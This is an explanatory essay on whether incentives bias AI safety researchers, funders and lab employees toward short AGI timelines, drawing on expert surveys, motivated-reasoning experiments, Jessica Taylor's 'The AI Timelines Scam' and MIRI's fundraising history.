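# Do incentives bias safety researchers, funders and AI lab staff toward short AI timelines?

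## What is the accusation, and whom does it cover?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and it is "short" if that date is soon. Many forecasters have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. Others ask about transformative AI, whose effect on the world would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts have shortened a great deal since 2020, and many of the people with the shortest ones work in charities, foundations and companies that benefit when others also expect advanced AI soon. Critics say that those interests have distorted the forecasts. The accusation covers safety researchers (who study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm) and their organisations, the philanthropic funders who pay for much of that research, and employees of the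 companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How far the forecasts have moved

Careful forecasters rarely name one year and instead spread probability over many. Their median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, but it doesn't show how unsure they are. AI Impacts is a research project that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. Its *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* summarises the answers as a 20% chance that it becomes feasible to automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. That leaves 60% of the probability spread over the 55 years in between, and another 20% for some later date or never. Someone can make the respondents sound alarmed or relaxed by quoting only the early or the late end, without misreporting a number.

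AI Impacts' main question is about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the median for each edition in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Median year | Years away |
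|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

ML researchers' forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, pointed out in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that the wait had shrunk by eight years, but six of those years had simply passed. The date moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and ChatGPT came out between the two.

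The wording of the question makes a larger difference than any of these shifts. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. The median answer was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 one, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND. Portfolio reports that it was 2098 in the latest edition, 56 years after the same survey's median for high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so wide. Both medians have moved earlier, though, and so have forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions. Sarma and colleagues write that estimates for AGI there went from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

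Some forecasts are now very short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over the best human research team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, had earlier given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The AI Impacts table covers a different event, so the dates aren't directly comparable.

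Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably under-counted researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it draws its names. Forecasts therefore shortened among a broad set of published researchers, many of whom presumably have no stake in a frontier lab and no safety grant, which makes the trend harder to blame on salaries and shares. This evidence is limited, however, because only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited to the latest survey replied, and it takes money from funders whom critics accuse.

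### What each group stands to gain

Safety researchers have an interest in short timelines mainly because these make their work more urgent. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes the argument before ChatGPT. People with short timelines thought that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and concluded that work on safety, security and international agreement should start at once. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would come in the next 30 years or so, and wanted people to focus on present problems such as bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. The safety field's claim on attention and money therefore depended on forecasts made by its own members.

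Funders' motives are less obvious, since a foundation gives money away. Critics say funders have an interest in being right about a large bet. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest funder of AI safety work in the period, has staked much of its reputation on the view that AI could be both very powerful and very dangerous. It also funds research on that question, including AI Impacts' surveys, so critics suspect that its grantees know which answers are welcome.

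For lab employees, the motive is money. Many hold shares or options that gain value as the company's valuation rises, and investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter from June 2026, discusses a study in which AI experts expected a bigger boost to productivity and growth than economists, superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) or the public did. It attributes part of the difference to "talking your own book", meaning promoting views that benefit your own investments. That remark is about growth, and it fits the study's findings on the speed of AI less well, because the public, who have no such financial interest, leaned towards rapid progress along with the experts, while the superforecasters were more cautious.

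An interest of this kind can also make a forecast more credible. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a useful signal because investors have "skin in the game", but they also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. These positions are compatible because an investor who is wrong about AGI loses money, while an employee who promotes an early date to a journalist risks little and may gain.

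### Who makes the charge, and what the accused reply

The best-known version of the accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House "AI czar". On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage, typically by backing requirements that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". He was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In it, Clark discussed being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles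 Make It a White House Target*. 404 Media quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature".

Sacks didn't mention a date, and his remarks bear on timelines only indirectly, because a danger fifty years off makes a poor case for new laws this year. Those who replied didn't mention dates either. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

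Critics of the safety movement have a different target, effective altruism, which tries to use money and careers to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said that more and more people were having second thoughts about "letting effective altruism set the agenda for the AI industry". The article covered AI Impacts' 2023 survey and the organization's funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main academic association for AI, declined to take part because he thought many questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He noted that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist.

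Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that beliefs within AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think". She said the charge that she and her colleagues were effective altruists was "probably hard to head off", which seems fair, since she does have that affiliation. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the questions identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Even if the critics are right that the wording is slanted, the slant would pull every edition the same way, so it can't by itself explain why the median fell by twelve years between two of them. A change in who answered could explain some of the fall, since AI Impacts widened its list of conferences in 2023.

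The narrower charge, that interests have shifted the forecast dates themselves, has come from inside the effective altruism movement and the overlapping rationalist community, which grew up around the website LessWrong. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at a safety research institute, made it bluntly in a 2019 essay, "The AI Timelines Scam". Others are milder. When Toner wrote that even "long" timelines had become short, one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this was true only "within people the author knows about in tech circles". The reader had recently heard a room of computational physicists laugh when asked whether AI might soon do their jobs, and one of them answered "not in our lifetimes".

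Forecasters accused of bias mostly reply that they are sincere or that events have supported their forecasts. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years working there and at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). His statement is more credible than the same words from a serving executive because he was leaving when he wrote it. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that many readers accused him of buying into the hype of AI chief executives when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. After 18 months, he concluded that he had underestimated the pace of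 progress. Todd was assessing his own forecast, and he could judge only intermediate progress because 2030 has not yet arrived.

### Four explanations that people confuse

These quarrels run together several different stories about why someone might sound as if AGI were near.

The crudest form of the accusation is that people lie or, put more gently, speak strategically, giving a public forecast that differs from their private belief because it is useful. For example, a founder who privately expects AGI in 2045 might tell investors 2030. Sacks seems to mean something like this by "strategy". Public statements can also be calmer than private beliefs. Coxon says that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private.

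Motivated reasoning doesn't require dishonesty, because people usually don't notice that they are weighing evidence to reach the conclusion they want. For example, a safety researcher whose grant is up for renewal might read one result that suggests rapid progress and another that suggests a plateau, look for errors only in the second, and sincerely believe the conclusion she reaches.

Selection can produce a group with short timelines without distorting anyone's judgement. If the ten students in a class of a hundred who most expect AGI soon go to work in AI safety, a poll of their new office will find shorter timelines than a poll of the other ninety. The same effect in reverse may explain the laughing physicists. Selection also affects surveys. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that only 15% of those invited had responded and that researchers unworried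 by AI might never have opened the invitation.

Finally, a person may plan for an urgent scenario without thinking it likely. A researcher might put AGI by 2030 at 15% and still choose only projects that would pay off by then, because she thinks her work would matter most in that scenario. Defence planners do this routinely. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a crisis over Taiwan, which calls for thorough preparation even if officials think it unlikely. Anyone who infers the researcher's forecast from her choice of projects will get it wrong, even though she has said nothing false.

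Only lying and motivated reasoning amount to the bias that critics allege. Selection doesn't make any individual's forecast less accurate, but it does make the group's forecasts unreliable evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. More than one explanation can apply to the same office or person, and distinguishing motivated reasoning from an honest change of mind requires separate tests.

Proving that an expert has a motive to predict AGI soon doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035, and an expert with no stake would say "soon" in 80% of the cases where AGI is coming by then and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. When that expert says "soon", the listener should raise his estimate to about 63%. If the expert instead had such a large stake that she would say "soon" 95% of the time in either case, her statement would carry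 no information, and the listener should stay at 30%. He should go below 30% only if she were more likely to say "soon" when AGI isn't coming by 2035 than when it is.

A reader can still check the reasons an invested expert gives, such as trends in computing power or test results. The accusers may have interests too, and a reader can check their claims in the same way. As a venture capitalist, Sacks has an obvious interest in start-ups facing few state regulations, but he could still be right about Anthropic.

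## How can motivated reasoning be told apart from honest updating?

Motivated reasoning is hard to detect because it feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. On her account, people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". Someone with a directional goal still tries to be rational. He searches his memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion he wants and builds a case that would persuade a neutral observer, without noticing that he has used only part of what he knows. If he can't build such a case, he gives up the conclusion.

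Kunda and a colleague ran an experiment that illustrates both the bias and its limits. Participants saw a man get a perfect score on some history questions and expected to play a trivia game either with him or against him. Those who expected him as a partner rated his knowledge more highly. Those who expected him as an opponent thought luck mattered more and that the average student was better at the task, but even they rated him above average. Kunda also describes a study in which men who expected to date a woman did not rate her as any more likeable when they knew only minor details about her, such as her taste in food. Kunda's explanation was that these details gave the men no basis for a more favorable view.

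Evidence about AI timelines is plentiful and mixed, so a well-read forecaster can make a respectable case for 2030 or for 2060, and a motive could shift a forecast by many years. Even a long and careful report could be biased. Kunda suspected that people who want both the truth and a particular answer often end up more biased, because they put their extra effort into justifying the answer they want, though she noted that nobody had seriously tested the idea.

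### Lawsuits and share tips

Having a stake in an outcome can distort people's predictions even when they are rewarded for accuracy. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 MBA students negotiate in pairs over a $100,000 claim for damages from a road accident. They randomly assigned the roles of plaintiff and defendant and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned cash or course marks for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. The roles must have caused this gap, because nothing else differed systematically between the two sides.

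In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to write down the weaknesses of their own case. Their gap was only $4,676, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the first group. In earlier experiments, warning people about the bias did not work. They expected their opponents to show it but considered themselves immune. So listeners shouldn't be much reassured when a lab employee says she is aware of her conflict of interest. A serious list of reasons why AGI might take decades would be better evidence that she had corrected for it.

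The bias seems to enter as people take in the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute it to selective evaluation of information. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated an experiment from the same series, in which some participants learned their role before reading the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew their role first settled less often, as in the original, but the effect was substantially smaller. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that background information made people's ideas of a fair outcome more self-serving in simulated negotiations where failure to agree led to a strike. Lab employees know more about AI than outsiders do, and they already know their own interests when they read each new result. Their knowledge could improve their forecasts, but it also gives them more material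 to build a biased case.

The best-known professional parallel comes from finance. In a 1999 study, Roni Michaely and Kent Womack looked at "buy" recommendations for companies that had recently gone public, comparing analysts at the bank that had managed the share sale with analysts at other firms. The stocks recommended by the bank's own analysts performed worse than the others before, at the time of, and after the recommendation. Investors did not fully allow for the bias. Michaely and Womack could detect it because they had unaffiliated analysts for comparison and later share prices to check the recommendations against. Their result doesn't settle whether the analysts had fooled themselves or were knowingly pleasing a client.

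### Why disagreement proves so little

Nobody assigns people at random to jobs at OpenAI or safety charities, so critics of their forecasts can't copy the lawsuit experiment. They usually know only that people with a stake expect AGI sooner than people without one. The economist Thaler (2020) points out in *The Fake News Effect* that motivated reasoning, in which people distort what they learn, is only one possible cause of such a disagreement. People may also have started with different beliefs (their "priors") or get their news from different sources.

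Thaler's model, simplified, treats a belief as a product of three things:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{strength of evidence} \times \text{pull of the motive}$$

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For someone with no motive, the last term is 1, which leaves Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

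Suppose an AI system completes a software job that takes an engineer a week, and that this is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it isn't. Ana, who has no stake in the matter, had put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Her odds double to 6 to 7, which is 46%. Ben started at 10% and should rise to 18%. If he badly wants AGI to be near, and that desire multiplies his updated odds by almost four, he will also end up at 46%. An outsider who hears only the two final numbers can't tell which person is biased. The political scientist Andrew Little has made the general point formally that for a person with a directional motive, there is an unmotivated person with a different prior who would report the same beliefs.

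Even watching someone reason may not show whether they are updating honestly. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and one that it did not. Both groups found more faults in the methods of the study that contradicted them. Bias could explain this, but Kunda conceded that the participants' existing beliefs may have made the unwelcome study seem less plausible. Checking a surprising result more carefully is often sensible. A safety researcher who looks for errors only in a paper that suggests AI progress will plateau could be protecting her grant, or she could have good reasons to expect rapid progress and so to doubt the paper.

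Thaler cites Tappin, Pennycook and Rand among researchers who argue that motives matter far less than unmotivated causes, such as a general reluctance to change one's mind or "lazy thinking". Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines. Colleagues tend to have similar interests, so those interests can't easily explain the disagreement. This offers some support for the view that prior beliefs matter, though a shared interest could still pull all the colleagues in the same direction.

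### Experiments that isolate the motive

One way to tell them apart is to compare people who probably have the same prior but different stakes. Kunda did this with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Men, who presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference. Kunda considered this stronger evidence of motivated reasoning than an older finding that smokers doubted the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, since smokers may already have believed that smoking was fairly safe.

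Thaler's solution was to give people news from which an unbiased person could learn nothing. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions about topics such as crime, refugees and gun laws. For each question, they gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge which. Since they had just called "higher" and "lower" equally likely, they should have expected either message equally often from either source, so the message gave them no information about which source had sent it.

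Participants nevertheless rated a message that suited their political party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from the reliable source than one that did not. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans, and it appeared again when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later. On neutral topics, ratings were in between. Different priors can't explain this, because the design removed their influence. Thaler's method could also be used on AI forecasters if the questions had checkable answers, such as how much a test score had risen in the past year.

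Psychologists and economists more often test for asymmetric updating, which means reacting more strongly to welcome news than to equally informative unwelcome news. This test is the easiest to apply to a public forecaster, but laboratory results are mixed. In Thaler's literature review, three papers found that people respond more to good news and five found no clear evidence of this. He thinks one difficulty is that people in these experiments react too little to any news, which makes a modest asymmetry hard to detect. A forecaster whose updates look balanced may therefore still have a small bias.

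### The Maes-Garreau law

Researchers have tested AI forecasts directly for one motive, the wish not to die. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that exciting future technologies will arrive just within their own lifetimes. He named this the Maes-Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. She had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Kelly said nobody had kept the data.

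Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked the law against 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if it gave a range. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate when the predictor was likely to die. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of that date. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years on each side of the expected death, about 17% would have fallen that close, so 22% is weak evidence that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives.

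AI Impacts reached the same conclusion in a different way. If everyone expected AI to arrive at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old would predict a much longer wait than a 60-year-old. But in a later version of the same data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, which is practically zero.

These results count against one kind of wishful thinking, but they don't show that today's forecasters are unbiased. The sample is small, and some people appear in it more than once. Kelly's original law also requires only that the predicted date fall within the person's lifetime. A 30-year-old who expected AI in 15 years would satisfy it, but Armstrong and Sotala's test would count his prediction as evidence against it. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI would not directly save anyone from death the way mind uploading might, so the motive may be weaker here. The wish to live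 longer is also a different motive from a financial interest, such as shares in Anthropic or a grant that needs renewing.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a second old joke, that AI is always about twenty years away. In their collection, 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The supposed motive is that such a date makes a researcher's work sound relevant but won't be proved wrong during his career. That explanation doesn't fit the AI Futures Project's forecasts of 2027 well, because the forecasters will soon find out whether they were right. The cluster may also arise because people who think AI is more than fifty years away, or will never come, have less reason to write an article naming a year. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a poll from a 2006 AI conference in which 82% of 123 answers put machines that could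 simulate every aspect of human intelligence more than fifty years away or never, and only 2% put them 11 to 25 years away.

The best-known result from Armstrong and Sotala's paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had apparently taken a spreadsheet column to show whether each person was an expert, when it actually recorded how that person had justified the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeated the result nine years later. The error doesn't affect the test of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column.

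When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". Müller and Bostrom found a similar difference in their survey of 2012 and 2013. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040 for AI that could do most human jobs, while the field's most-cited authors gave 2050. In both cases, the group more involved in AGI expected it sooner. Motivated reasoning would produce this difference, but so would self-selection, and we can't tell from either dataset which explanation is right.

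### How far to discount an interested speaker

To decide how much to trust a speaker who says AGI is coming soon, a listener needs to estimate how often she would say that if it were true and how often she would say it if it were false. He can do this without knowing whether she is lying or has fooled herself.

The listener in the earlier example gave AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and moved to 63% when an expert with no stake said "soon". Suppose instead that the expert has a stake, and says "soon" in 95% of the cases where it is true and 60% of those where it is false. Out of 1,000 such cases, AGI arrives by 2035 in 300 of them, and she says "soon" in 285 of those. She also says it in 420 of the other 700. She is therefore right in 285 of the 705 cases where she says "soon", so the listener should move to about 40%.

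| | Listener's belief after "soon" | Listener's belief after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with no stake | 63% | 10% |
| Expert with a stake | 40% | 5% |

The interested expert is more persuasive than the neutral one when she speaks against her interest. She says "not soon" in only 15 of the 300 cases where AGI is coming soon and in 280 of the 700 where it isn't, so a listener who hears "not soon" should lower the probability that AGI is coming soon from 30% to about 5%. A lab employee who publicly moves his forecast from 2028 to 2035 deserves particular attention for the same reason.

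Several biased experts can also provide good evidence together if they judge independently. If a second expert with the same stake independently says "soon", the listener should raise his estimate from 40% to 52%. But if she works with the first expert and formed her view from the same conversations, her agreement adds much less, and his estimate should stay closer to 40%.

These percentages are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the 60%. If the stake made the expert say "soon" in only 30% of the cases where it was false, hearing it from her would raise the listener's estimate to about 58%, nearly as high as hearing it from the neutral expert would. To dismiss a forecast because of the forecaster's job, a critic needs some evidence that the job makes false alarms much more common.

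### What to look for in a forecaster's record

How forecasters respond to news can help distinguish motivated reasoning from honest updating. Someone who shortens their timeline by two years after an impressive new model, but doesn't change it after an equally informative disappointment, is giving more weight to evidence for short timelines. The comparison works best if they said beforehand which results would change their forecast and by how much. A long run of shortened forecasts doesn't by itself show bias, because the news may really have pointed toward shorter timelines.

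A change of belief after someone takes a job is another warning sign, because self-selection can explain only the beliefs they already held when they were hired. The change has to be larger than among similar people who didn't take such a job, since forecasts have shortened almost everywhere since 2020. Even then, new employees may have learned something that outsiders don't know. Such before-and-after comparisons are rare.

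Once enough forecasts have come due, the most useful sign of motivated reasoning is errors that lean in one direction. Thaler found that people trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them, but only on topics where he expected motives to matter. He concluded that the direction of people's errors partly reveals what they want to believe. Unbiased forecasters can also miss in the same direction when a single event surprises them all, so a fair test needs many separate questions and a comparison group that answered the same questions but had no stake in them. Google's internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on the company's prospects, produced records that researchers could check in this way. If interests are distorting AI forecasts, the predicted dates should tend to be too early, especially among people with more to gain.

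## What do safety researchers gain if timelines are short?

Jessica Taylor published "The AI Timelines Scam" in July 2019. She had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has worked on smarter-than-human AI since 2000. Her essay argues that people who work on AI stand to gain from predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon. The discussion below it contains most of the objections that people still raise.

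### Taylor's argument and the replies

The essay begins with an unnamed AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably come within 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help others build AGI even sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie" because nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought his conclusion was the most likely one.

One reader defended the secrecy by comparing it to secrecy about nuclear weapons, where openly discussing whether a bomb was possible would have had downsides. Another replied that an organisation can publish its probabilities, withhold the dangerous details, and say how much its view depends on those details. Outsiders could then at least check later how accurate the forecast was.

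Taylor also argues that optimistic entrepreneurs usually raise more money. Her example is Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. The EU gave the project €1.3 billion, but the prediction was wrong. This example fits an AI company better than a safety charity, because Markram was promising to build something himself, whereas a safety researcher who says that AGI is ten years away is forecasting what other people will build.

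Short timelines also make rivals more frightening. In conversations about AI risk, Taylor had heard people argue that DeepMind, China or someone else would soon develop AGI, so "we" had to build it first and make it safe. She compared this to the "missile gap", the false claim that the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than the United States, which helped to justify building more American ones. The argument needs a short timeline, since few people would pay to win a race that ends in fifty years. However, it mostly helps organisations that build AI, and most safety charities don't build it.

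Her last piece of evidence is how the field treats critics. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he argued in 1965 that the methods of the time were insufficient for AGI. Taylor thought something similar was happening to Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. In one exchange that her readers discussed, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, challenged Marcus to stop making a career of criticising it "without proposing practical alternatives". Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to build AGI can't meet that demand.

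But this hostility is poor evidence of a bias toward short timelines. One reader noted that the field attacked Dreyfus because it thought AGI was near, whereas Marcus's opponents accused him of pretending that anyone seriously thought it was near. LeCun himself was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away.

Taylor called her evidence highly suggestive but not proof. She didn't claim that everyone involved was consciously lying, and she thought the same dynamics would operate either way. She accepted that technical arguments matter for forecasting AGI, and she denied inferring from businesses' excessive optimism that AGI must be far off. She also admitted she couldn't rule out an equally strong bias toward long timelines.

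Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that "scam" was the wrong word for honest reports of unconsciously biased reasoning. He also thought Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay about bias toward long timelines or toward either American political party. If people can tell the same kind of story whichever side is right, it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that some cases are stronger than others.

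Alexander's objection is the stronger argument about the overall direction of bias. Taylor gives good reasons why some pressures favour short dates, but she doesn't weigh them against opposing pressures, such as the respectability of long timelines among academics. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would be a reasonable start.

Alexander also pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked in nonprofits, so business motives couldn't explain their views. Sarah Constantin, another writer in the rationalist community, replied that nonprofits and academics have even more incentive than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. Universities and think tanks sell knowledge, and a technology with great opportunities and great risks creates demand for their guidance. Her point weakens Alexander's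 defence of the nonprofits, but the incentive she describes is to call AI dangerous, which doesn't require short timelines, because an adviser can find plenty of clients for a danger that is decades away.

Six years later, one of the original commenters admitted to having been much too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. The commenter wrote that "AI boosters", whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people underrated AI. That doesn't settle whether the boosters were right about AGI. Taylor had cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, a forecast that runs to 2029.

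### How urgency raises money

Funders influenced by effective altruism commonly compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much extra work would help). A short timeline can raise the first two. If AGI is ten years away, a disaster would hit people alive now, including the donor's children. Other people would also have less time to solve the problem, so each extra year of work would be a larger share of all the work done on it.

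The effect on importance depends on the donor. A donor who cares as much about future generations as about the present one would find human extinction about as bad in 2070 as in 2035. For that donor, the date matters mainly because it determines how much work others will do first and whether it makes sense to wait.

Grant applicants usually have to explain why a funder should pay for their project now. A researcher who expects AGI in ten years has an easy answer. If she came to expect it in forty, the funder could reasonably ask her to wait until people know more about what the dangerous systems will look like. She might have other good answers, but she would have to rewrite the application and might lose the grant.

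But short timelines make safety work less tractable. Suppose AI safety has a constant 1,000 researchers, and one more wants to start a five-year project that is useless until she finishes it. The table shows the share of the field's total work she would contribute before AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | Field's work by then (researcher-years) | Share added by the project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,000 | none, because the project is unfinished |
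| 6 years | 6,000 | 0.083% |
| 10 years | 10,000 | 0.050% |
| 20 years | 20,000 | 0.025% |
| 40 years | 40,000 | 0.013% |

The numbers are invented, but the gain doesn't rise steadily as the date gets closer. It is greatest when the date falls just after the project ends, and if the date is three years away there is nothing to fund. In practice other people also need time to use her results, so the date that most helps her application is probably about ten years away.

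The forecast that best suits an organisation depends on the kind of work it does. A programme that trains students needs time for them to graduate and do their own research. A protest campaign could have an effect within months, so a date only two or three years away can help it raise money. If fundraising were driving forecasts, campaigners should therefore give earlier dates than training programmes and research institutes.

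### Do forecasts cluster at the convenient date?

Before ChatGPT, timelines came fairly close to what Taylor's theory predicts, which is a date near enough to be urgent and distant enough for research to help. The "short" timelines that Toner recalls from that period were 10 or 20 years, and the organisation in Taylor's essay also gave 20. But people who sincerely thought AGI was 10 or 20 years away would have given the same dates.

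Later forecasts fit the theory less well. A forecaster who cared mainly about funding for long research projects would want to keep predicting AGI in about ten years, moving the date back by a year every year. Many forecasts have instead moved much closer. In their 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. That would leave too little time to train a doctoral student or even finish a two-year grant.

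Very short timelines can also make safety work look hopeless. Until about 2022, MIRI's main activity was technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then said publicly that he didn't expect this kind of research to succeed in time. MIRI (2025) describes its newer work as "raising an alarm" about the race to build superintelligent AI. MIRI's belief that time was short therefore weakened the case for the work that donors had supported for two decades. MIRI did find something else to ask them to fund, so the belief hurt the organisation less than it hurt the old research programme.

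Some campaigners say they don't need a date. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, argues that most changes in forecasts make no difference to anyone with a strong plan, and that a pause would be worth seeking on almost any timeline. But the post also says a good estimate can be worth making "as a tool for outreach", so the motive Taylor described exists even among people who think forecasts get too much attention.

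### MIRI's appeals and income

MIRI has held enough public fundraisers to allow a rough comparison between its income and the forecasts of the time. In the summer of 2015, its director, Nate Soares, called the moment "critical" for the field of AI. Soares (2015) reports that the fundraiser that summer was MIRI's biggest up to then, with 263 donors giving $631,957, or about $2,400 each. MIRI (2017) reports that a later fundraiser passed the last of its three targets and collected the full $300,000 available from a matching scheme.

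MIRI ran no fundraising appeals for six years after 2019 because it received large gifts in 2020 and 2021. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)*, an online reference page, puts MIRI's 2021 revenue at $25.6 million, its highest ever. MIRI planned to ask for money again in 2024, but found that it already had just over two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024).

MIRI resumed its appeal in December 2025 with a target of $6 million. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left, and its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. MIRI aims to keep at least two years' spending in reserve, which at the 2026 rate would be $16 million, or $6 million more than it expected to have. Its budget and reserve policy are therefore enough to explain the target, without a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

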